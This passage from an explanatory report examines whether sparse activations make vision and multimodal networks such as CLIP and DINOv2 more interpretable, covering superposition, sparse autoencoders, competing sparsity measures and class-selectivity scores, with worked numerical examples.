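# Sparsity as a sign of interpretability in vision and multimodal networks

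## What is sparsity in a network, and why was it expected to aid understanding?

Sparsity is the property of a set of numbers that most of them are zero, or close to it. In an artificial neural network the numbers in question are usually activations, the values that the network computes on the way from an input to an output. Activity is sparse when few of these values are large at any one time. (Engineers also call a network sparse when most of its connection weights are zero. That is a separate matter, and has more to do with speed and memory than with meaning.)

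Researchers in interpretability, the study of what a network computes and how, have long assumed that sparser representations should be more interpretable. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) calls this a common assumption in the field. It came from neuroscience, and a family of tools now depends on it. The assumption is an empirical claim that can hold for some networks and not others.

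### Units, tokens and a shared space for images and text

A network consists of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its input numbers and passes them through a simple non-linear function such as ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is one scalar output of a layer, often a single neuron. In a convolutional network, a layer slides a small filter across the image and records the response at every position. The resulting map, called a channel, counts as one unit because one filter produced all of it. Researchers who need a single number per image can average the map over positions, as *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) does.

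A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and turns each square into a vector called a patch token. A 224×224-pixel image cut into 16×16-pixel squares gives 196 patch tokens. Each layer updates these tokens, using an operation called attention to add to each token a weighted mixture of the others. Most vision transformers also have a CLS token (short for "class"), an extra vector that doesn't correspond to any square. It collects information from the patches, and a classifier typically uses it as a summary of the whole image.

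CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, joins an image network to a text network and is trained on images with captions. Training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions. This places images and text in one space, where a simple similarity score can compare them. DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta that is often compared with CLIP, was trained on images alone.

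Activity in such networks can be sparse in different ways. A layer has population sparsity if few of its units are active for a given image. A unit has lifetime sparsity if it is active for few images, and locality if its response covers only a small region of the image. Having one of these properties does not imply having the others. For example, if the same ten units in a layer of a thousand fire for every image, the layer has high population sparsity, but those ten units have no lifetime sparsity.

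### From economy to legibility

The physiologist Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that sensory systems economise on nerve impulses. In 1972 he included this idea among five "dogmas", which are reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*. According to this dogma, the sensory system is organised to represent the stimulus as completely as possible with the minimum number of active neurons. Perception would then depend on a fairly small number of active "cardinal cells", each quite selective.

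Forty years after the first proposal, Barlow (2001) gave up part of it in *Redundancy reduction revisited*. He now thought that minimising the total number of neurons was a bad idea, and it did not fit the anatomy, since some two million fibres leave the human eyes while the first visual area of the cortex holds about a billion neurons. He still defended keeping the number of active neurons small, for two reasons that he treated as independent. The first is that impulses use a lot of energy. The second is that an animal needs to learn how often things happen, and a dense code generally has no neuron that is active only for the event of interest, so there is nowhere for a clean count to accumulate. Ten binary neurons can distinguish about a thousand states, but in the simpler of two models that Barlow analysed with Tony Gardner-Medwin, reliably and efficiently estimating how often each state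 occurs took about as many neurons as there were states.

Meanwhile, physiologists had been finding selective neurons. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described neurons that responded to lines of one orientation and width. The MIT neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin imagined an extreme case in a story for his students, which Zimmer (2009) retells in *Can a Single Neuron Tell Halle Berry From Grandma Esther?* In the story, each of us has neurons that only recognise one particular person or thing. These hypothetical neurons became known as "grandmother cells". In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported human neurons that came close, responding to pictures of one celebrity and to few others, though the same group later titled a paper "Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding".

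The result that did most for the reputation of sparse codes in vision came from a computer. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wrote a patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ with weights aᵢ, and searched for the patterns and weights that minimise

E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over pixels. The second penalizes activity spread over many weights more than the same activity concentrated in a few. The constant λ sets how much this penalty counts relative to the error, and σ only fixes the scale. They tried several functions for S, including the absolute value, and got similar results. They ran the procedure on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. Although nothing in the algorithm specified edges,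 nearly all of the 192 patterns that emerged were small, oriented, edge-like shapes, each tuned to one scale, much like the preferences of simple cells in the visual cortex. Principal components analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without favoring sparsity, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch.

The paper argues for sparseness on grounds of efficiency, because the outputs are more independent of one another, which suits later stages of processing. The result is also easy to read as a success for interpretability, since a person can recognize the learned patterns as edges, but that is not the paper's argument. Eight years later, *Sparse coding of sensory inputs* (Olshausen and Field, 2004) listed four advantages of such codes: they increase the capacity of associative memories, make the structure of natural signals explicit, are easier to read out at later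 stages of processing, and save energy.

"Easier to read out" means easier for the next stage of neurons to use, which is a different claim from easier for people to understand. Lecture slides by Olshausen describe a trade-off between capacity and ease of readout. A dense code can represent very many things but is hard to read out, a code with one unit per thing is easy to read out but represents few, and sparse codes lie in between. With 100 units, a code with one unit per thing can represent 100 things, while patterns of five active units can represent about 75 million. All of this can be true even if a person who inspects the units cannot tell what any of them stands for, so the claim that people can read sparse codes needs separate evidence. Some of the earliest came from text. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, recount how Brian Murphy and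 colleagues in 2012 replaced dense word vectors with sparse, non-negative ones. Precision on a task in which people must spot the word that does not belong rose from 46 to 92 per cent. This result may not carry over to images, because their parts do not come with names as words do.

### Why single units mix concepts

A unit that responds to one concept is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. Image networks contain both. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point to units that clearly respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues give the example of a polysemantic neuron that responds most strongly to images of cars and cats. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a single neuron in a language model may respond to city names, date formats and programming-language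 tokens.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features (loosely, properties of the input) than it has units by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. If features are directions, their vectors should add. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues give an example from a vision transformer, where the vector for a picture of an elephant plus the vector for a picture of a pink ball is close to the vector for a picture of both.

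A small example shows how the overlap works. Suppose a layer with two units stores three features as vectors: "dog snout" as (0.5, 0.87), "car wheel" as (0.5, −0.87) and "red" as (−1, 0). These are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. To read a feature back, we take the inner product of the layer's activity with the feature's vector and apply ReLU. An image with only a snout produces the activity (0.5, 0.87). The inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the negatives to zero, so the read-out is perfect. With a snout and a wheel together, the activity is (1, 0) and both features come back at half strength. With all three present, the vectors cancel, the activity is (0, 0), and no feature can be read back.

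So the scheme works as long as features seldom coincide. If each of the three features is present in half of all images, independently, two or more coincide in half of images. If each is present in 5 per cent, two or more coincide in 0.7 per cent. But the individual units become harder to interpret. The first unit is polysemantic, because it has the value 0.5 for both a snout and a wheel. It is also non-zero for all three features, so it is active more often than any one of them is present.

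Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to see when such arrangements arise. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in pairs that point in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They also worked out which of several layouts gives the lowest error for three features in two dimensions. The best layout changed abruptly with the features' sparsity and relative importance. They say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

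Superposition doesn't have to affect every unit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a network may keep dedicated units for its most important or frequent features and compress the others. A polysemantic unit is also not proof of superposition by itself, because the mixing can have another cause. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random initial weights can leave a network with polysemantic neurons even when it has more neurons than features.

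### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer does hold many rare features as overlapping directions, we should be able to find those directions and rewrite the layer's activity as a longer, sparser list with one feature per entry. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, gives conditions for recovering a sparse vector from a shorter one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this rewriting. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, apply an SAE to patch tokens, and their version illustrates the standard steps.

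Take one activation vector x with d entries. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix and adds an offset, which gives a much longer vector h = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc. ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, and the result is the code f = ReLU(h), whose entries are the latents. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these parameters to minimise

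‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents' sizes (the L1 norm). One of the dictionaries that Stevens and colleagues trained on CLIP has 24,576 latents, for tokens with 768 entries.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) places this work in the line of research that Olshausen and Field began, which explains the resemblance to their 1996 cost function. Their follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), already dealt with codes that have more elements than the input has dimensions. The input is now a network's activity instead of pixels, and the encoder produces the code in one pass, whereas Olshausen and Field solved a new optimisation problem for every image.

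The L1 term penalises the size of a latent as well as its presence, so training shrinks latents that ought to be large. Most later versions replace it with a rule about which latents may be active. Suppose the encoder gives the values 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4 for one token and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 for another. TopK keeps the k largest values for each token, so with k = 1 it keeps 3.0 and 0.9. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across the whole batch, with k as the average number per token. With k = 1, it keeps 3.0 and 1.2 from the first token and none from the second. This lets a complicated patch use more latents than a plain one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. Training then penalises the number of active latents (L0) directly, using an approximate gradient because the count has no usable gradient of its own.

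The remaining two versions change more than the cut-off. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in nested groups and is trained to reconstruct the activation well from the first group alone, from the first two together, and so on up to the full dictionary. General features tend to end up in the early groups and details in the later ones. The nesting doesn't limit how many latents may fire, so the design also uses a rule such as BatchTopK. Matching pursuit replaces the one-pass encoder with a repeated search. It picks the dictionary direction that best fits the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. It stops after a set number of rounds, which caps L0.

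None of these objectives includes readability. In their theoretical account, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues say that sparse coding can recover the hidden variables behind the data if their assumptions hold. They add a further assumption, marked as optional, that a person could interpret those variables.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Researchers test interpretability in several ways. One is to see whether people can predict what a unit responds to. Colin and colleagues show people nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine contrasting ones, then ask which of two new images belongs with the first set. People can pass this test without putting the shared pattern into words. A stricter version would ask them where in the image the unit responds.

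Another test is whether a person or a language model can name the feature. Names based on only a few pictures are unreliable. Stevens and colleagues found a latent for CLIP that fires on the Brazilian flag, the skyline of Rio de Janeiro and the paving of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. They also found a latent for DINOv2 that fired on Brazilian pictures, but the images that activated it most strongly in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, were of lamps.

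Matching units to annotations removes the need for a human judge. Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares a unit's responses with labels that people have already drawn on images, so a unit can only score for concepts on the list. In the most demanding sense of "interpretable", a feature must help a person explain why the network answered as it did. Stevens and colleagues test this by encoding a token with an SAE, changing one latent, and decoding the result. They add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that nothing else differs, and compare the network's output before and after the change.

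The case for sparsity depends on three inferences, each of which can fail: that a sparse response represents a single concept, that a person can understand a response to a single concept, and that a response a person can understand helps to explain what the network does. In the example above, if snouts and wheels each appear in 5 per cent of images, a unit that responds to either is inactive on at least nine images in ten. That is sparse by most standards, but the unit still represents two concepts. A latent may also track a single property for which people have no concept. Elhage and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a chemical structure that AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, has learned to represent but biologists have not yet discovered. Finally, switching off a latent with a clear name may make no difference to the output.

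## How is sparsity turned into a number?

To test any of these inferences, a researcher first has to decide which responses count as sparse by choosing which activations to compare and which formula to apply to them. Two teams that choose differently can correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether the same network is sparse.

### One table, three readings

Suppose we show four images to a layer with four units and write down every response.

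| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beach | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row shows population sparsity, which is at its maximum here because only one unit is active for each image, the fewest possible unless the layer doesn't respond at all. Each column shows lifetime sparsity. Unit 1 has none because it responds equally to every image, so it can't help tell the images apart.

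If we move the 5s onto the diagonal, so that each unit responds to a different image, the table becomes sparse in both directions. If we put all four 5s in the dog's row, each unit responds to a single image but the dog activates the whole layer. All three tables contain four 5s and twelve zeros, so the share of zeros is 75 per cent in each. Averaging that share over rows gives the same result as averaging it over columns, because both averages cover the same sixteen cells. We can tell the arrangements apart only by looking at how the number of zeros varies from row to row and from column to column.

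Some learning algorithms rule out the lopsided tables in advance. *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning* (2014) sets a target in which exactly one unit is active for each input and every unit is active for the same number of inputs, which is the diagonal table. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) describes a looser condition, high dispersal, in which all units have about the same total activity. High dispersal excludes the table above but allows a layer in which every unit responds to every input.

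Without such constraints, population and lifetime sparseness can differ a good deal. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* applies the same formula across 256 model neurons and across 1,000 image patches, and notes that the two measures are surprisingly poorly correlated for some coding schemes. They also differ in SAEs for language models, which activate only a small subset of their latents on any one token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that a substantial fraction of the SAE's latents nevertheless fire on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens.

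Each cell of the table summarizes responses at many positions in the image, and locality is measured across those positions. If the cells hold averages over 196 patches, the dog's 5 can come from a response of 5 on every patch, or from a response of 49 on twenty patches and 0 on the rest. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's tokens and instead filled each cell with the number of patches on which the latent exceeds 0.2. A very strong response on one patch then counts as 1, and a response just above 0.2 on every patch counts as 196.

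The choice of axis can change what a network learns even when the sparsity score stays the same. In *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, Hoyer split a collection of face photographs into a set of template images and a table of how strongly each template appears in each photograph. When he required a sparseness of 0.8 within the templates, they became local parts of faces. When he instead required 0.8 in the table of strengths and left the templates unconstrained, they covered the whole face. In this report's terms, the first constraint imposes locality and the second imposes lifetime sparsity. Hoyer concluded that there is no general answer to what should be sparse.

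Lifetime sparsity does not depend on what the images show. Class selectivity measures whether a unit's preferred images share a label, and the Monosemanticity Score measures whether they resemble one another.

### Eight formulas and two vectors

The row, column or map we picked is a vector x of n numbers. The table below gives eight formulas for its sparsity when all entries are zero or positive. Most also work for negative entries if we take absolute values first. L2 stands for √(Σxᵢ²), the vector's ordinary length. The last two columns apply each formula to A = (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and B = (1, 1, 0, 0).

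| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of non-zero entries | 4 | 2 |
| Fraction of zeros | 1 − L0/n | 0 | 0.50 |
| L1 | Σxᵢ | 10.3 | 2 |
| Hoyer | (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1) | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Gini | 1 − 2 Σₖ (x₍ₖ₎/L1) · (n − k + ½)/n, entries sorted from smallest to largest | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Treves–Rolls | (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n), where a = (Σxᵢ/n)² / (Σxᵢ²/n) | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Kurtosis | mean of (xᵢ − x̄)⁴, divided by the squared variance, minus 3 | −0.67 | −2.00 |
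| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ = xᵢ/L1 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Lower values of L0, L1 and entropy mean a sparser vector, as do higher values of the other measures. B is sparser by the measures in the first three rows, and A is sparser by the other five.

The Hoyer measure uses the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm, which equals 1 when only one entry is nonzero and √n when all n entries are equal. With four entries, the ratio ranges from 1 to 2. For A it is 10.3/10.0015, or 1.03, close to the sparse end. For B it is 2/1.414, or 1.41. The formula then reverses and rescales this range so that 1 means sparsest and 0 means least sparse.

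The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of income or wealth. We sort the entries from smallest to largest, turn each into a share of the total, and weight the shares by rank so that the smallest entry gets the largest weight. With four entries the weights are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The index is 1 minus twice the sum of the weighted shares. That sum is 0.14 for A and 0.25 for B, so their indices are 0.72 and 0.50. With n entries the index is at most 1 − 1/n, so A is close to the maximum of 0.75 for four entries.

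Neuroscientists mostly use the Treves–Rolls measure, in a version that William Vinje and Jack Gallant rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It equals (1 − a)/(1 − 1/n), where n is the number of entries in the vector and a is the squared L1/L2 ratio divided by n. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* applies it to the units of a model, once across units and once across stimuli. The paper on contrast normalization leaves out the division by 1 − 1/n, an omission that matters little for 256 neurons but would cap a vector of four at 0.75. For vectors of equal length, the Treves–Rolls and Hoyer measures always give the same ranking, because both depend only on the L1/L2 ratio, but their values differ. If 1 per cent of the entries in a long vector are active, all equally, Treves–Rolls and Gini both give 0.99, while Hoyer gives about 0.90.

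Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. A bell curve has a value of 0, and *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* counts responses as sparse when they fall in the tails more often than they would under a bell curve. The formula measures distance from the mean and ignores direction. A unit that is on for 1 per cent of images and one that is on for 99 per cent both have a kurtosis of about 95, so kurtosis alone cannot distinguish a unit that rarely responds from one that almost always does. Raising 2 to the entropy gives an effective number of active entries, which is 2 for B and 1.18 for A.

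The disagreement over A and B comes from A's three small entries. For this reason, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, distinguish the share of units that stay inactive, which they call activity sparseness, from population sparseness, which can be close to its maximum even when many units have small non-zero responses. Whether A is really sparser depends on what the 0.1s do. If they are noise, A has one active unit, but if later layers use them, an explanation of only the 10 leaves out part of the code, even if that part is a small share of the total.

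In real networks the measures often agree well enough. In *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2017) showed 2,000 synthetic texture images to two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG, and to a third model built on sparse coding. Sparser layers responded more strongly to textures with natural-looking structure than to textures without it. This result was qualitatively the same whether they used lifetime sparseness, population sparseness, kurtosis or a measure of how often units do not fire.

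### Hurley and Rickard's six criteria

Because so many formulas are in use, it helps to have a principled way to choose among them. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) proposed six criteria for a good measure and checked fifteen measures against them. Four of the criteria come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on wealth inequality, and the names reflect that origin.

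| Criterion | Requirement | L0 | L1 | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving some activity from a larger entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity | no | no | yes | yes |
| Scaling | Multiplying all entries by the same positive number changes nothing | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rising tide | Adding the same amount to every entry lowers sparsity | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloning | Appending a copy of the vector to itself changes nothing | no | no | no | yes |
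| Bill Gates | Once one entry is large enough, making it larger still raises sparsity | no | no | yes | yes |
| Babies | Appending a zero raises sparsity | yes | no | yes | yes |

Only the Gini index meets all six. The Hoyer measure fails cloning and nothing else.

Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that meets Robin Hood and scaling must also meet Bill Gates. Moving the same small fraction of every smaller entry to the largest one is Robin Hood in reverse, so it raises sparsity. Rescaling the whole vector to restore the smaller entries to their old values then leaves sparsity unchanged. The result is the original vector with a larger top entry and higher sparsity. A similar argument derives babies from Robin Hood, scaling and cloning, so whether a measure meets all six criteria depends mainly on four.

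B shows how Hoyer fails on cloning. Doubling (1, 1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) leaves half the entries active, but the Hoyer score drops from 0.59 to 0.45, while Gini stays at 0.50. This could mislead someone who compares layers of different widths or dictionaries of different sizes. The effect shrinks as vectors grow, and Hurley and Rickard say that cloning is a debatable requirement for some uses. They count both measures as meeting all the criteria if every vector has the same length.

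Measures outside Hurley and Rickard's list of fifteen also meet all six criteria, so the Gini index is unique only within that list. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (Maronidis, Chatzilari and colleagues, 2016) presents a family of such measures, of which the Gini index is the simplest. The Theil index from economics, which is log n minus the entropy of the shares, also meets all six. (The entropy measures that Hurley and Rickard tested have different formulas and meet at most two.)

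A more basic doubt is whether inequality is the right thing to measure. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses the Hoyer measure because it does not depend on scale, but notes that it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity. A vector can score as highly sparse without containing any zeros, as A shows. Conversely, Maronidis and colleagues argue that a vector of five entries all equal to 10⁻¹⁰ is not sparse, since no entry matters more than another. That is sensible for compressing a signal, but in a network it means that an image to which a layer barely responds can get the same score as one that activates every unit.

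L0 does badly on these criteria. Hurley and Rickard object that it gives a negligible value the same weight as a large one and that noise makes it useless. But it is a reasonable measure for TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, where inactive latents are exactly zero and contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so L0 counts how many dictionary directions a person would have to consider.

### What can go wrong in practice

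Counting zeros works with ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input. Many vision transformers instead use GELU (Gaussian error linear unit), which multiplies each input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. An input of −1 becomes −0.16, and −2 becomes −0.05. If the inputs to four units are 3, −0.5, −1 and −2, a ReLU layer has one non-zero output and a GELU layer has four. The Hoyer measure, computed on absolute values, only falls from 1 with ReLU to 0.88 with GELU. The activation function can affect the other measures too. Zhuang and colleagues found much lower sparseness when they trained a version of AlexNet with a sigmoid, whose output is always above zero, than when they used ReLU.

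The Treves–Rolls measure was made for firing rates, which cannot be negative, so it can fail when units have negative outputs. For (1, −1, 1, −1), where every unit is equally active, it gives 1.33 on a scale that should end at 1, because the entries cancel in the sum. Taking absolute values first gives the correct answer of 0, but it also erases the difference between +1 and −1, which may play different roles in the network.

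Instead of requiring exact zeros, researchers usually count a response as inactive if it falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, A has one active entry and B has two, which reverses the L0 ranking. Zylberberg and DeWeese note that higher thresholds give higher sparseness. For example, *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports that about 0.5 per cent of neurons in the monkey's primary visual cortex respond to a given natural image. It counts only responses above half of a neuron's maximum, so a lower threshold would include more neurons.

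Like any threshold, L1 depends on scale. A has an L1 of 10.3, against 2 for the other vector, so it counts as less sparse. Dividing A by ten lowers its L1 to 1.03 and makes it count as sparser, although the pattern of activity has not changed. Scale can also affect how sparseness changes during learning. Zylberberg and DeWeese ran Olshausen and Field's own sparse-coding program and changed only the size of the random starting patterns. Sparseness rose during learning when the initial patterns were large and fell when they were small. Small patterns need large weights to rebuild an image, and the cost function penalises large weights heavily, so the program begins by switching off many units that add little.

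Lifetime sparsity depends on both the unit and the set of images. More than a hundred of the 1,000 classes in the standard version of ImageNet are dog breeds, so a perfect dog detector would fire on roughly one ImageNet image in nine, on about half of a collection of cats and dogs, and on no satellite photographs. Lim and colleagues saw a similar effect in a latent for hockey and skating. Its mean activation was low on collections of flowers and pets and higher on a collection of food photographs, which included a picture with a hockey game in the background.

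Dead units, which never fire for any image, make a layer look sparser than it is. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit for studying vision models, includes more than 80 trained SAEs. One of these reads the CLS token at an early layer of CLIP and has 49,152 latents, of which 712, or 1.4 per cent, are active on an average image. But only about 1,250 of the latents (2.54 per cent) ever fire, so more than half of the working latents are active at once. Dead units also raise the Gini index, because it meets the babies criterion, which requires a measure to rise when a zero is appended, and a dead unit appends a zero to every row of the table. For lifetime sparsity, a dead unit's column contains only zeros, so the Hoyer, Gini and Treves–Rolls formulas all give zero divided by zero. Dead units then raise the average if the software gives each a score of 1, but not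 if it leaves them out.

The word "sparsity" in a paper or a column heading may refer to its opposite. Lim and colleagues use "sparsity (activated frequency)" for the share of images on which a latent fires, which is its density. A reader who missed this would reverse one of their observations. They found more interpretable latents among those that fired often and strongly, while many of the rare, weak ones made no sense to them. Joseph and colleagues use the word both ways in one paper. Their abstract says that vision SAEs have lower sparsity than language SAEs, and a section heading says that they have higher sparsity, but both mean that L0 is higher. In neuroscience, *Population imaging at subcellular resolution supports specific and local inhibition* uses a "lifetime sparseness" that is close to 1 when a neuron responds uniformly to all smells. According to *Towards Understanding Sparse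 Filtering*, lifetime sparsity is often called selectivity, a term that other authors reserve for a preference for a class.

### Counting per patch, per image and per word

Joseph and colleagues' comparison between images and language has several of these problems. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, they cite SAEs with 12 to 74 active latents per token. For a version of CLIP that cuts each image into about 50 patches, their own SAEs needed 500 or more per patch to explain a comparable share of the variance. The highest figure is 122,631 active latents on a single CLS token, from an SAE that someone else trained on the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator. That SAE still works well for steering the generator.

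Per token, then, the code for images is at least seven times as dense as the code for text. Joseph and colleagues point out that GPT-2 takes up to 1,024 tokens, about 20 times as many as CLIP has patches, and that dividing the 500 active latents per patch by 20 gives 25, well within the language range. This amounts to counting per input instead of per token. An image has about 50 × 500 = 25,000 activations, counting a latent again on each patch where it fires. A full GPT-2 text has between 12,000 and 76,000, so there is no gap between images and text when activations are counted per input.

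But the result depends on treating a photograph as equivalent to 1,024 tokens of text, or several pages of a book. If we compare the photograph with a 25-token caption, the caption has between 300 and 1,850 activations and the image is again far denser. The data don't show which text an image should be compared with. The total also doesn't show how many different latents a person would have to inspect, because 25,000 activations could come from 500 latents that fire on every patch or from thousands that fire on a few patches each.

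The conversion for the CLS token is harder to defend. Joseph and colleagues divide its 122,631 active latents by the number of patches, which gives about 479, and then adjust for the length of a text to reach about 120. But all 122,631 are active together in one vector, and someone trying to read that vector couldn't ignore most of them just because it summarises many patches. They also suggest explanations that don't rely on rescaling, though they leave the question open. Images may simply carry more information per token than words do, and the training methods, which came from work on language, may suit images badly.

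Even within one SAE, measured sparsity can depend on the kind of token. Joseph and colleagues trained an SAE on all the tokens of an early CLIP layer and found an average L0 of 718 over all tokens but only 10 on the CLS token, which has gathered little information by then. At the last layer, the average was 1,405 over all tokens and 1,189 on the CLS token. Lim and colleagues, working near the output of a CLIP model with smaller patches, found an L0 of 25 for an SAE trained only on CLS tokens and 149 for one trained on all tokens.

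L0 also depends on how hard the designer pushed for sparsity. On CLS tokens from a larger CLIP model, Lim and colleagues obtained an L0 of 17,571 with no L1 penalty, 29 with their usual penalty and 6 with a penalty ten times stronger. The reconstruction error rose from practically zero to 0.0026 and then 0.0069, so two L0 figures are comparable only at a similar reconstruction error. In a TopK autoencoder, the designer sets L0 directly. Joseph and colleagues chose k = 64 for one set of SAEs on CLIP's CLS tokens, and the measured L0 is 64 at all twelve layers.

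## Is a unit that responds to one class a detector of that class?

A unit can be sparse without being selective. The ImageNet validation set holds 50,000 images, 50 from each of 1,000 classes. Suppose a "lighthouse unit" fires on all 50 images of lighthouses and on nothing else, while a "scattered unit" fires on a single image from each of 50 classes. Each fires on 0.1 per cent of the images, so they have the same lifetime sparsity. But only the lighthouse unit is selective, because we know the class of the image when it fires.

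Interest in such units grew after *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) reported that a convolutional network trained to name scenes had also learned to detect objects without being taught to. Whether a unit counts as a detector depends a good deal on the measure used.

### Scoring a unit against a class

The table shows scores for both units, assuming each responds with 1 whenever it fires. The scattered unit gets the same scores for any of its 50 classes.

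| Measure | Definition | Lighthouse unit | Scattered unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | (mean for the preferred class − mean for the rest) / (sum of the two means) | 1 | 0.91 |
| Precision | share of the images above a threshold that belong to the class | 100% | 2% |
| Hit rate | share of the class's images that are above the threshold | 100% | 2% |
| False-alarm rate | share of all other images that are above the threshold | 0% | 0.1% |
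| Informedness | hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 1 | 0.02 |
| Localist criterion | every image of the class activates the unit more than any other image does | met | not met |

Unlike the other measures, the class selectivity index is high (0.91) for the scattered unit, which we built to be unselective. The unit's mean response is 0.02 for each of its 50 classes and about 0.001 for the images outside that class, because 950 classes contribute only zeros. The index depends on the ratio between these means, which is about 20 to 1. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme case, a unit that responds to only one image in the whole collection and scores 1, the maximum. A very sparse unit can therefore get a high index for almost any class it responds to, so a correlation between sparsity and this index is partly a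 result of how the index is calculated.

The next four measures need a threshold, and the choice of threshold can change whether a unit counts as a detector. Suppose that a class contains 50 images and that the 20 images that activate a unit most strongly all belong to it. With the threshold just below those 20, precision is 100 per cent and the hit rate is 40 per cent, so someone who looks only at the top 20 images will see a perfect detector. A lower threshold that catches 45 of the 50 but also admits 405 other images raises the hit rate to 90 per cent and reduces precision to 10 per cent.

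Yet those 405 images are only 0.8 per cent of the 49,950 outside the class. They far outnumber the hits because the class is rare. If half of the images came from this class, the same unit with the same threshold would have a precision of 99 per cent. We therefore need both measures, because precision measures how likely an image is to belong to the class when the unit fires in a particular collection, while informedness measures how well the unit separates the class from everything else.

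Precision can also be perfect when the proposed label is too broad, and hit rate can be perfect when it is too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a unit that fires on pets and test it on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Everything that activates the unit is an animal, so the label "animal" gets the same perfect precision as the correct label "pet". The unit fires on every dog, so "dog" gets a perfect hit rate. (They call the first quantity recall and the second precision.) They then tested 18 measures by removing half of a concept's labels or adding surplus ones, either of which should lower the score on a good measure. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score, the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union, which is the number of images with both the response and the concept divided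 by the number with either. Scores based only on the most strongly activating images failed.

### Overlap with a labelled region

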